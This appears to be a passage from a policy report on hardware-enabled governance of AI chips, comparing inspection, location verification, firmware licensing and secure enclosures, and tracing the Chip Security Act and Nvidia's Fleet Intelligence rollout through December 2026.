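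Inspection and new hardware also differ in what happens if a government leaves the treaty. If it expels the inspectors, their seals immediately lose most of their value, because nobody can examine them. A device that enforces a limit could keep enforcing it until the government defeated the device's protection or the firmware expired. This could give other governments time to respond, but it might also make some governments unwilling to install the devices.

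## How to assess and compare proposals

Two mechanisms that serve the same policy goal can differ greatly in price, security and the power they give an authority. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* recommends answering four questions before adding security features to semiconductors: which chips to cover, which systems to cover, what the policy requires, and whether the solution is commercially viable. The third includes how much certainty counts as success. It suggests that trade measures might succeed at 80 percent, that an export control agency might be satisfied with 95 percent compliance, and that critical defense systems could demand more.

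A small percentage can still be a large number of chips. If 5 percent of 10,000 exported H100s reached the wrong users, those 500 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 58 days. An agency worried about such runs would also need to set a maximum number of diverted chips.

### Nine criteria

| Criterion | Question | Possible measure |
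|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does it achieve the stated goal? | Share of violations it detects or stops, and how quickly |
| Security | Could a named adversary defeat it? | Cost of an attack per chip, estimated from independent tests |
| Privacy | What does it reveal, and to whom? | A list of all data that leave the site, with their recipients |
| Cost and lost performance | What does it cost in money and speed? | Dollars per chip per year, and percentage of speed lost |
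| Burden on honest users | How often does it interrupt lawful work? | Lost chip hours and staff hours per year |
| Time to deploy | When would it start to matter? | Months until the first chip has it, and until most computing power does |
| Coverage | Which chips does it leave out? | Computing power outside the scheme, as a share and as a total |
| Resistance to misuse | What could the authority do with it? | The most harmful possible action, and how many parties must agree to it |
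| Acceptance by buyers | Would customers still buy the chip? | The discount they want compared with an unprotected chip |

The cost of an attack depends on how many chips the attacker wants to use:

cost per chip = F ÷ N + c

An attack costs F/N + c per chip, where F is the one-time cost of developing it, N is the number of chips attacked and c is the cost of repeating it on each chip. If F is $10 million and c is $1,000, an attacker pays $101,000 per chip for 100 chips but $2,000 per chip for 10,000. The repeat cost c is usually high for a physical attack but may be close to zero for a software flaw, which makes the flaw more dangerous to a large scheme even if it is harder to find.

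Security standards offer a starting point for testing. CNAS noted in December 2024 that the US standard FIPS 140-3 defines four security levels for secure processors. It recommended that NIST look for gaps in how such standards apply to AI hardware. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding requirements that cover high-performance chips and attacks that infer secrets from physical signals such as power use.

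Coverage depends on which chips the scheme is meant to include. Aarne and Petrie distinguish "comprehensive deployment", which covers every chip above a performance threshold, from "targeted deployment", which selects chips by their likely use or user. A targeted scheme could cover every chip it targets and still miss most of a country's computing power.

A rising share can also be misleading. Suppose every chip made from today has a mechanism and total computing power doubles each year. Older chips would provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three, but they could still do as much computing as before until their owners retired them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will run for years with limited guarantees or none.

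It makes sense to set minimum levels of effectiveness and security first, then compare the proposals that meet them on the other criteria. Adding up scores for the nine criteria would be a poor way to choose, because low cost and good privacy cannot make up for a mechanism that the owner can switch off.

### Who might cheat

A security rating means little unless it specifies the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-proof" to mean that no relevant attacker has the abilities and budget to tamper with the device. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof against a company but not against a government.

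The three contexts that CNAS distinguished in January 2024 differ in how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery:

- In a minimally adversarial context, they spend little and are very anxious not to be caught.
- In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very large amounts and do not care who finds out.

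Ansari groups adversaries by who they are and what they can do. Commercial actors mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licensing, which existing techniques such as secure boot can in principle address. Well-resourced non-state groups can also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States have specialized laboratories and may be able to compromise a chip's design or manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues warn that some tools for examining and altering chips are becoming cheaper, so the boundaries between these groups can shift.

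An evaluator needs both scales, since a rich adversary may fear discovery and a poorer one may not.

| Example | Type of actor | Context |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company tempted to underreport its computing | Commercial | Minimally adversarial |
| A treaty member hiding a training run | State | Covertly adversarial |
| A criminal group using smuggled chips | Non-state | Openly adversarial |
| A government that has seized foreign-owned chips | State | Openly adversarial |

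### When tamper evidence is enough

Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware in treaties while accepting that a government laboratory can open and edit a chip. A treaty that required perfect protection might therefore never get it. But a large violation would require editing thousands of chips, and if each attack leaves evidence, inspectors can find it by checking a random sample. A government that wants to stay in the treaty then has a strong reason not to tamper with the chips.

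This argument is convincing for a covertly adversarial state, but not for smuggled chips or a government that has expelled the inspectors.

It is also weaker if a violation can finish before the next visit. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s. If unannounced inspections happened at random times, once a year on average, there would be a 92 percent chance that no inspector came during those 29 days. With one visit a month on average, the chance would still be 38 percent.

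Continuous surveillance could catch such a run sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concludes that reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors.

Some attacks leave no evidence on most chips. An attacker could open one chip, find a flaw and then exploit it through software on all the others. A change to the design before production would also leave every seal intact. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying chip designs so that a successful attack would affect only a fraction of the chips.

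### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's four ratings correspond to technology readiness levels, a common scale from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system in use).

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, coarse power monitoring |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Delay-based location checks, chip registries, attestation with commercial hardware |
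| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Meters on chips, proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that several parties must sign, network limits built into chips |

Ansari's summary lists the 20 mechanisms as 26 entries because some have versions at different stages. Eight entries are currently deployable, seven are near-term, eight require R&D and three are speculative. The deployable entries all rely on people, records, legal controls or ordinary monitoring. None needs a security feature on the chip, so none is a hardware-enabled mechanism in the sense used here.

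Ansari assigned the ratings alone, from a review of published work and without a panel of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The ratings may miss unpublished progress by chipmakers or intelligence agencies, and they leave out overheads such as chip area and power use. At least one rating should be rechecked. Ansari considers workload classification deployable in cooperative data centers and cites the 95 percent accuracy figure, but that figure came from a test that contained only training jobs.

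Estimates of development time vary partly because they cover different amounts of work.

| Source | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Leading firms make the hardware secure enough | 18 months to 4 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Engineers develop a secure processor and enclosure for existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years |
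| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Manufacturers produce chips with stronger security, and these come to dominate the stock | 2 to 5 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Manufacturers add new circuits, and older chips stop being useful for the most advanced models | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The two-year minimum in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* looks optimistic, because Petrie and Aarne allow at least 2.7 years just for older chips to lose their importance. Ansari cites CNAS for a period of four years after development. These are researchers' estimates, and the periods begin only after companies commit to the work.

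Another view of readiness comes from the August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy that led to the paper by O'Gara and colleagues. The paper was written mostly by university researchers, together with staff of the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

The paper concluded that researchers had not extensively tested existing tamper protections on the high-performance chips used to train AI. Much of the earlier research concerned low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and may combine several pieces of silicon in one package. If chipmakers would not cooperate, the paper suggested starting tests on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It also favored mechanisms that work on existing chips, because each year of delay increases the number of chips without governance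 mechanisms.

### Ten thousand chips in a third country

Suppose a cloud company in a third country buys 10,000 new H100s, and the exporting government wants to keep them out of a forbidden country. It considers five options:

- **Yearly inspection.** Inspectors check the serial numbers of 300 randomly chosen chips once a year.
- **Host software.** A program on each server reports its location every day.
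- **Location checks.** Each chip signs a daily reply to a nearby landmark server.
- **Firmware licensing.** Each chip also needs a new license every 30 days, which the issuer grants only if the chip has passed its location checks.
- **Secure enclosure.** The same checks and licenses apply, but an enclosure protects the chip and its keys and erases the keys if someone breaks in.

The last three options build on each other because a license or an enclosure does not show where a chip is. The table's ratings are judgments, not test results, and the effectiveness ratings apply only if nobody has defeated the mechanism.

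| Criterion | Yearly inspection | Host software | Location checks | Firmware licensing | Secure enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Security | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good in principle |
| Privacy | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Cost and lost performance | Good | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Burden on honest users | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
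| Time to deploy | Now | Now | Near-term | About a year | 1 to 3 years |
| Coverage of these chips | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good, if fitted before export |
| Resistance to misuse | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Acceptance by buyers | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |

**Effectiveness.** If the company diverts 1,000 chips at a random time, the next inspection is six months away on average. By then the chips could have performed about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Host software or a location check could raise an alarm within a day, but the chips would keep running. Licenses would stop them after 15 days on average, or about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Spare licenses would increase the number of operations.

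**Security.** A company can stage an inspection, as in CNAS's Malaysian case, or edit its host software. Location checks depend on each chip's key staying secret, and licensing also depends on firmware without serious flaws. An enclosure would protect the key better, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

**Privacy.** A location check reveals a chip's approximate location, and a license reveals little more. Inspectors see inside the data center, and host software could collect far more than a location.

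**Cost.** Shavit assumed that one person could inspect 1,000 chips a year, so checking 300 would take one inspector about four months. Landmark servers would cost less than $100 per chip over several years if the full cost of the $1 million network that CNAS mentions were divided among these chips. Using Avellar and Grunewald's higher figures, the cost would be $250 to $1,250 per chip per year. An enclosure is much harder to price, but it would complicate cooling and the replacement of faulty chips, about 45 a year at the rate given earlier.

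**Burden and acceptance.** The issuer would have to grant about 122,000 licenses a year, and a failed renewal would stop an honest customer's chip. A false tamper alarm could do more lasting harm. Buyers will therefore probably prefer options that only report information, though the Chinese regulators' questions to Nvidia show that tracking can also meet resistance.

**Coverage and misuse.** Because the chips are new, the maker can install any firmware before shipment and does not have to persuade owners to update. Licensing lets the license issuer stop all 10,000 chips unless several parties share control. The enclosure makes such a shutdown harder for the owner to evade.

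### How the adversary changes the ranking

The next table ranks the options, with 1 as the best. The ranking is based first on effectiveness and security, and then on cost, burden and the risk of misuse when options would work about equally well.

| Option | Minimally adversarial | Covertly adversarial | Openly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly inspection | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Host software | 2 | 5 | 5 |
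| Location checks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Firmware licensing | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Secure enclosure | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A minimally adversarial company would not spend much to deceive the government and would hate to be caught. Location checks give such a company a good reason to comply, and they cannot stop its work. Host software could reasonably substitute for the checks until they are ready. The enclosure ranks last because its extra protection would cost far more than the risk justifies.

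A covertly adversarial company might pay to copy keys or stage an inspection. The enclosure ranks first because it protects the keys. A copied key could defeat both location checks and licensing, but location checks rank higher because a likely alarm may deter a company that fears discovery, even if its chips would keep running. Since the enclosure is not ready, location checks would probably be the best available choice, with random inspections to catch copied keys.

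An openly adversarial buyer does not care about alarms, so being able to disable the chips matters most. Licensing moves up to second place, and would rank first of the five until the enclosure is available. But one firmware flaw might let the buyer bypass licensing on all 10,000 chips at little cost per chip. If the likely adversary is a government with its own laboratory, even the enclosure might fail, and the exporter might do better to send fewer chips or none.

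CNAS's proposal for conditional export licenses would let governments test a mechanism in easier settings before relying on it in harder ones. In an example CNAS gave in December 2024, the Commerce Department would normally approve chip exports to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates if the chips had secure location verification, and normally refuse them if they didn't.

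## Adoption of location verification by governments and chip companies

In the 10,000-chip example, location checks ranked first only against a company that strongly wanted to avoid being caught. Lawmakers and chip companies have nevertheless taken up location checks before any other mechanism. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law on these checks, and Nvidia had announced that it would require location software at some of its customers' data centers.

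### Why location came first

An export license already specifies where a chip may go, so a location check can enforce an existing rule. Enforcing a limit on training would first require a threshold and a way to count operations.

Lawmakers have also cited specific smuggling cases. A letter to Nvidia that the Senate Banking Committee published in June 2026 lists several from Justice Department prosecutions, including the alleged diversion of servers worth $510 million and exports or attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips worth $160 million.

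In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

Foster was planning a bill to require checks that chips were where their export licenses allowed, and to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill he and seven colleagues introduced in the House later that month required only the location checks at first. These checks are easier for customers to accept because they can leave the chip running.

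### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate on May 8, 2025, and the House version followed a week later. The Senate text (U.S. Congress, 2025) sets out two stages.

In the first stage, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to require location verification on advanced AI chips. A chip would need it before being exported, re-exported to another country or transferred within a foreign country. License holders would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

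In the second stage, the Commerce and Defense Departments would spend up to a year studying additional mechanisms. These would include ways to verify workloads and to change how illegally acquired chips function, possibly by throttling them or shutting them down. The study would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism on a large scale. Commerce would then have up to two years to require any mechanisms it considered appropriate.

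The bill leaves the choice of technology open, defining a "chip security mechanism" as anything enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or a physical security measure. It also lets the Commerce Department keep a registry of each exported chip's location and current user.

The requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. Chips already installed abroad would therefore not need location verification unless someone moved or resold them, and a smuggler would be unlikely to declare a resale.

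### The AI Action Plan and China's questions

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The recommendation imposed no requirements on chip companies, but Republican sponsors of the Chip Security Act could use it to present their bill as the president's policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar says that the bill advances the plan "by implementing location verification".

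The same month, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown capabilities in its H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The bill was less than three months old and had not made any chip traceable, but it had given foreign customers a reason to ask whether American chips had these capabilities.

Nvidia responded in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that such features would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The company also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

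These statements do not rule out location verification. A customer can knowingly install software that reports a chip's location but cannot shut the chip down, and the objection about hackers is much weaker against such software than against remote shutdown.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software now called Fleet Intelligence. It lets customers track the performance of their GPUs across data centers, and it could also indicate which country the GPUs are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling.

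### How inspections entered the bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, a week after the indictment in the Super Micro smuggling case. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case had given the bill new urgency. The committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0, according to the legislative record in The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. (Bloomberg Government describes a voice vote.)

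The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), extends the deadline for the first requirement from 180 days to one year. It also adds periodic on-site audits to the list of accepted mechanisms, so a company might be able to comply without adding anything to its chips.

Both changes appeared before the vote. A draft dated July 15, 2025, on the U.S. House of Representatives website already listed audits, along with certifications by US companies that all their chips were accounted for. A late-August amendment, also published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), included the one-year deadline.

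Representative Bill Huizenga, the lead House sponsor, offered a more detailed version on June 28, 2026, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The table compares U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) with the bill as introduced. The amendment shows how much the proposal had changed, but it is not the text that congressional leaders agreed on in December.

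| Provision | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Within one year, a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible form of location verification | Site audits, attestations by trusted companies, replies to a landmark server, or other methods Commerce approves |
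| Reports to BIS | Mandatory when a license holder has credible information about diversion or tampering | At Commerce's choice, when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries |
| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Shutdown | Commerce must study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing |
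| New hardware | No restriction | Nothing directs Commerce to require physical changes for location verification |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden US competitiveness and certain other conditions apply |

In the amendment, an "attestation" is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a message signed by a chip. A US-headquartered company or its subsidiary could use attestation if it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company might therefore need no location checks at its foreign data centers. This makes sense if such companies are unlikely to resell chips secretly, but it relies on trust in the company instead of technical evidence.

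CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that audits protect offline deployments, which cannot respond to a landmark server.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can arrange for the right equipment to be there, as in the Malaysian smuggling case. The objection is sound, but Commerce could largely address it by requiring unannounced visits in its regulations. The amendment also lets Commerce vary the mechanisms by region and company, so it could accept a yearly audit from a low-risk owner and demand frequent location checks elsewhere.

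Commerce's optional reporting rule would cover missing evidence as well as detected violations. A company might have to notify BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, but would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This delay resembles the grace periods described earlier and should reduce reports caused by network faults.

The shutdown provision prevents anyone from reading the section as an order to require a kill switch, but it does not expressly forbid one. CSIS described a draft that prohibited features capable of disabling chips without due process, but the bill as introduced contains no such prohibition.

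### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology and semiconductor trade associations also argued in a letter that the technology needed years of further review. According to CAIS Action Fund, the associations wanted it "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect.

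CAIS Action Fund replies that this creates a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system globally without deploying it. It also cites working prototypes on Nvidia H100s and quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

The objection that location verification is untested is largely fair for signed delay checks on AI chips whose owners want to cheat. The H100 prototype is rudimentary, and the published tests on rented GPUs timed the host machines rather than the GPUs. The claim that verification is infeasible is less convincing, because the main steps use established techniques and nobody has identified a physical obstacle to ruling out that a chip is in a distant country. That claim is also weak for inspections, which export officials already carry out. Commerce could introduce delay checks gradually, starting with a few thousand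 chips, which would provide test results without requiring a global system at the start.

In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the bill's requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". The magazine noted that his account went further than Nvidia's public statements. Nvidia did not respond to its requests for comment.

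Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and nobody has published a record of the conversations. Even if his account is accurate, the industry's concerns about cost, customers' reactions and reliability could be valid, since a company may be able to build a feature without knowing how often it would fail across a million chips. Nvidia's announcement at the end of the month is better evidence of what the company considers practical.

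### Nvidia's announcement of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programs. It would now require neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs for AI work, to use Fleet Intelligence if they were outside the United States. Chief executive Jensen Huang was due to answer questions in Congress that week about how Nvidia's chips had reached China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

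The software is free, and Nvidia presented it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to check that products had stayed where they were allowed to be.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not specify which GPU models were covered or what would happen to a company that refused. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties.

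Martin spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and slow sales to honest customers. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval for GPUs, which is the incentive behind conditional export controls.

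Nvidia may also have had less to lose in China than in 2025. By December 2026 it had told investors not to expect revenue from China and had stopped selling the H200 there. Chinese objections to tracking would still matter to sales of less advanced chips, which brought in $2.4 billion in the region in the three months ending in October.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, and made it generally available in May. Most of its functions have nothing to do with export controls. Operators use them to find overheated chips, failing memory, slow connections and idle GPUs. The service works as follows:

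1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs.
2. The agent collects telemetry, which includes each GPU's power use, temperature, activity and errors. It also checks that the drivers, firmware and BIOS settings are consistent.
3. The agent continuously sends this information to a cloud service run by Nvidia.
4. The service combines the reports into an inventory of the customer's GPUs across all its data centers.
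5. On supported models, attestation uses cryptography to confirm that a GPU is genuine and that its configuration is intact.

The Fleet Intelligence agent has no shutdown function. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it only reads data. Fleet Intelligence is therefore an evidence mechanism. If a chip appears to be in the wrong country, Nvidia or BIS can investigate, but the chip keeps running.

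Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that others can audit it. Customers worried about hidden functions can check what the program collects and sends, but the code doesn't show how Nvidia's cloud service uses the data or whether a particular operator is running an unmodified copy.

Attestation could help with the second problem, but TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence offers it only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The software also works with the older Hopper generation, but without attestation, so reports about those chips depend more on the operator's honesty. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the models in the alleged $160 million smuggling case.

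The basic agent counts as ordinary monitoring software under this report's definition. Attestation makes it partly hardware-enabled, because a GPU's key can help prove which device is responding.

### What the 100,000 GPUs show

Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that the number was growing. This suggests that the service can collect reports from many GPUs without causing problems serious enough to deter customers, which is partial evidence against the claim that monitoring is untested.

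Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not publish the total number of its GPUs in use, so nobody can tell what share the 100,000 represents. Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud, but it has not said whether the 100,000 include any of them. It also gave no breakdown by country or model, and no outside party has checked the figure. If most of the GPUs were H100s in the United States, the figure would be little evidence about attestation or about smuggling in Southeast Asia.

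The coverage figure also doesn't measure how many diverted chips the software has detected. Until now, customers have used the software by choice, and a company planning to resell chips had little reason to volunteer. Making it mandatory will bring in some less willing customers, but only among neoclouds. A front company that buys servers through a reseller and never rents them out may not be covered by the requirement.

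More useful figures would include the share of Nvidia's exported GPUs that use the software, the number of failed location checks, and the number of those failures traced to diversion. BIS could also test the inventory by inspecting a random sample of the GPUs listed in it.

### Telemetry and timed replies

A delay-based check uses a trusted server to time a reply that the chip signs. Fleet Intelligence instead starts with reports from a program on the owner's machine, a difference that matters most when the owner is dishonest.

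Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia uses Fleet Intelligence on 1,000 GPUs and secretly sells 100 of them to a buyer in China. If the neocloud does not interfere with the software, the reported inventory will shrink to 900, and an auditor can ask what happened to the other 100. This is an improvement over an annual inspection, which might not reveal the sale for months.

If the neocloud falsifies its reports about H100s, the service has no attestation to help detect it. The neocloud could not produce valid signatures for Blackwell GPUs without the chips' keys. However, a GPU moved to China could still produce a valid signature, so detecting the move would require a delay check or an inspection.

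Nvidia may already use a similar method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communications latency and telemetry to assess whether chips are at authorized locations. However, TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify locations during audits. An outsider could not judge how much protection the latency measurement provides without knowing whether the GPU signs each reply, who measures the time, and how far away the measuring servers are.

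Delay checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not two data centers in the same city. The checks also cannot show who is renting the chip, which is why Nvidia's announcement separately committed to applying the new remote access rule worldwide.

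### The defense bill in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had reportedly given the last necessary approval the day before.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law, because the final defense package had not been published or passed. The package has passed every year for the last half century, so the agreement to include the Act greatly improved its chances. A year earlier, however, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from that year's package. Eastland reports that the Act had already survived the stage at which the administration usually seeks its final changes.

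According to Eastland, the agreed version would direct Commerce to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. "Inventory monitoring" could describe Fleet Intelligence even if the software never measures the delay of a signed reply, so Commerce would have to decide how much evidence is enough. If it accepted any customer-installed monitoring program, companies could comply quickly, but the system would be weakest against the customers most likely to cheat. A stricter rule could accept software reports from low-risk owners and require signed delay checks or unannounced inspections from other owners.

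The final text could change the deadlines in Huizenga's June amendment. If it kept them and the bill became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to report its recommendations to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and issue the final rule by the end of the year. Commerce could require stronger mechanisms after further study, but companies might not have to comply with those until the end of 2030.

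According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. The bill would revive the second part of his 2025 plan and move US policy from recording where chips are to controlling whether they can run.
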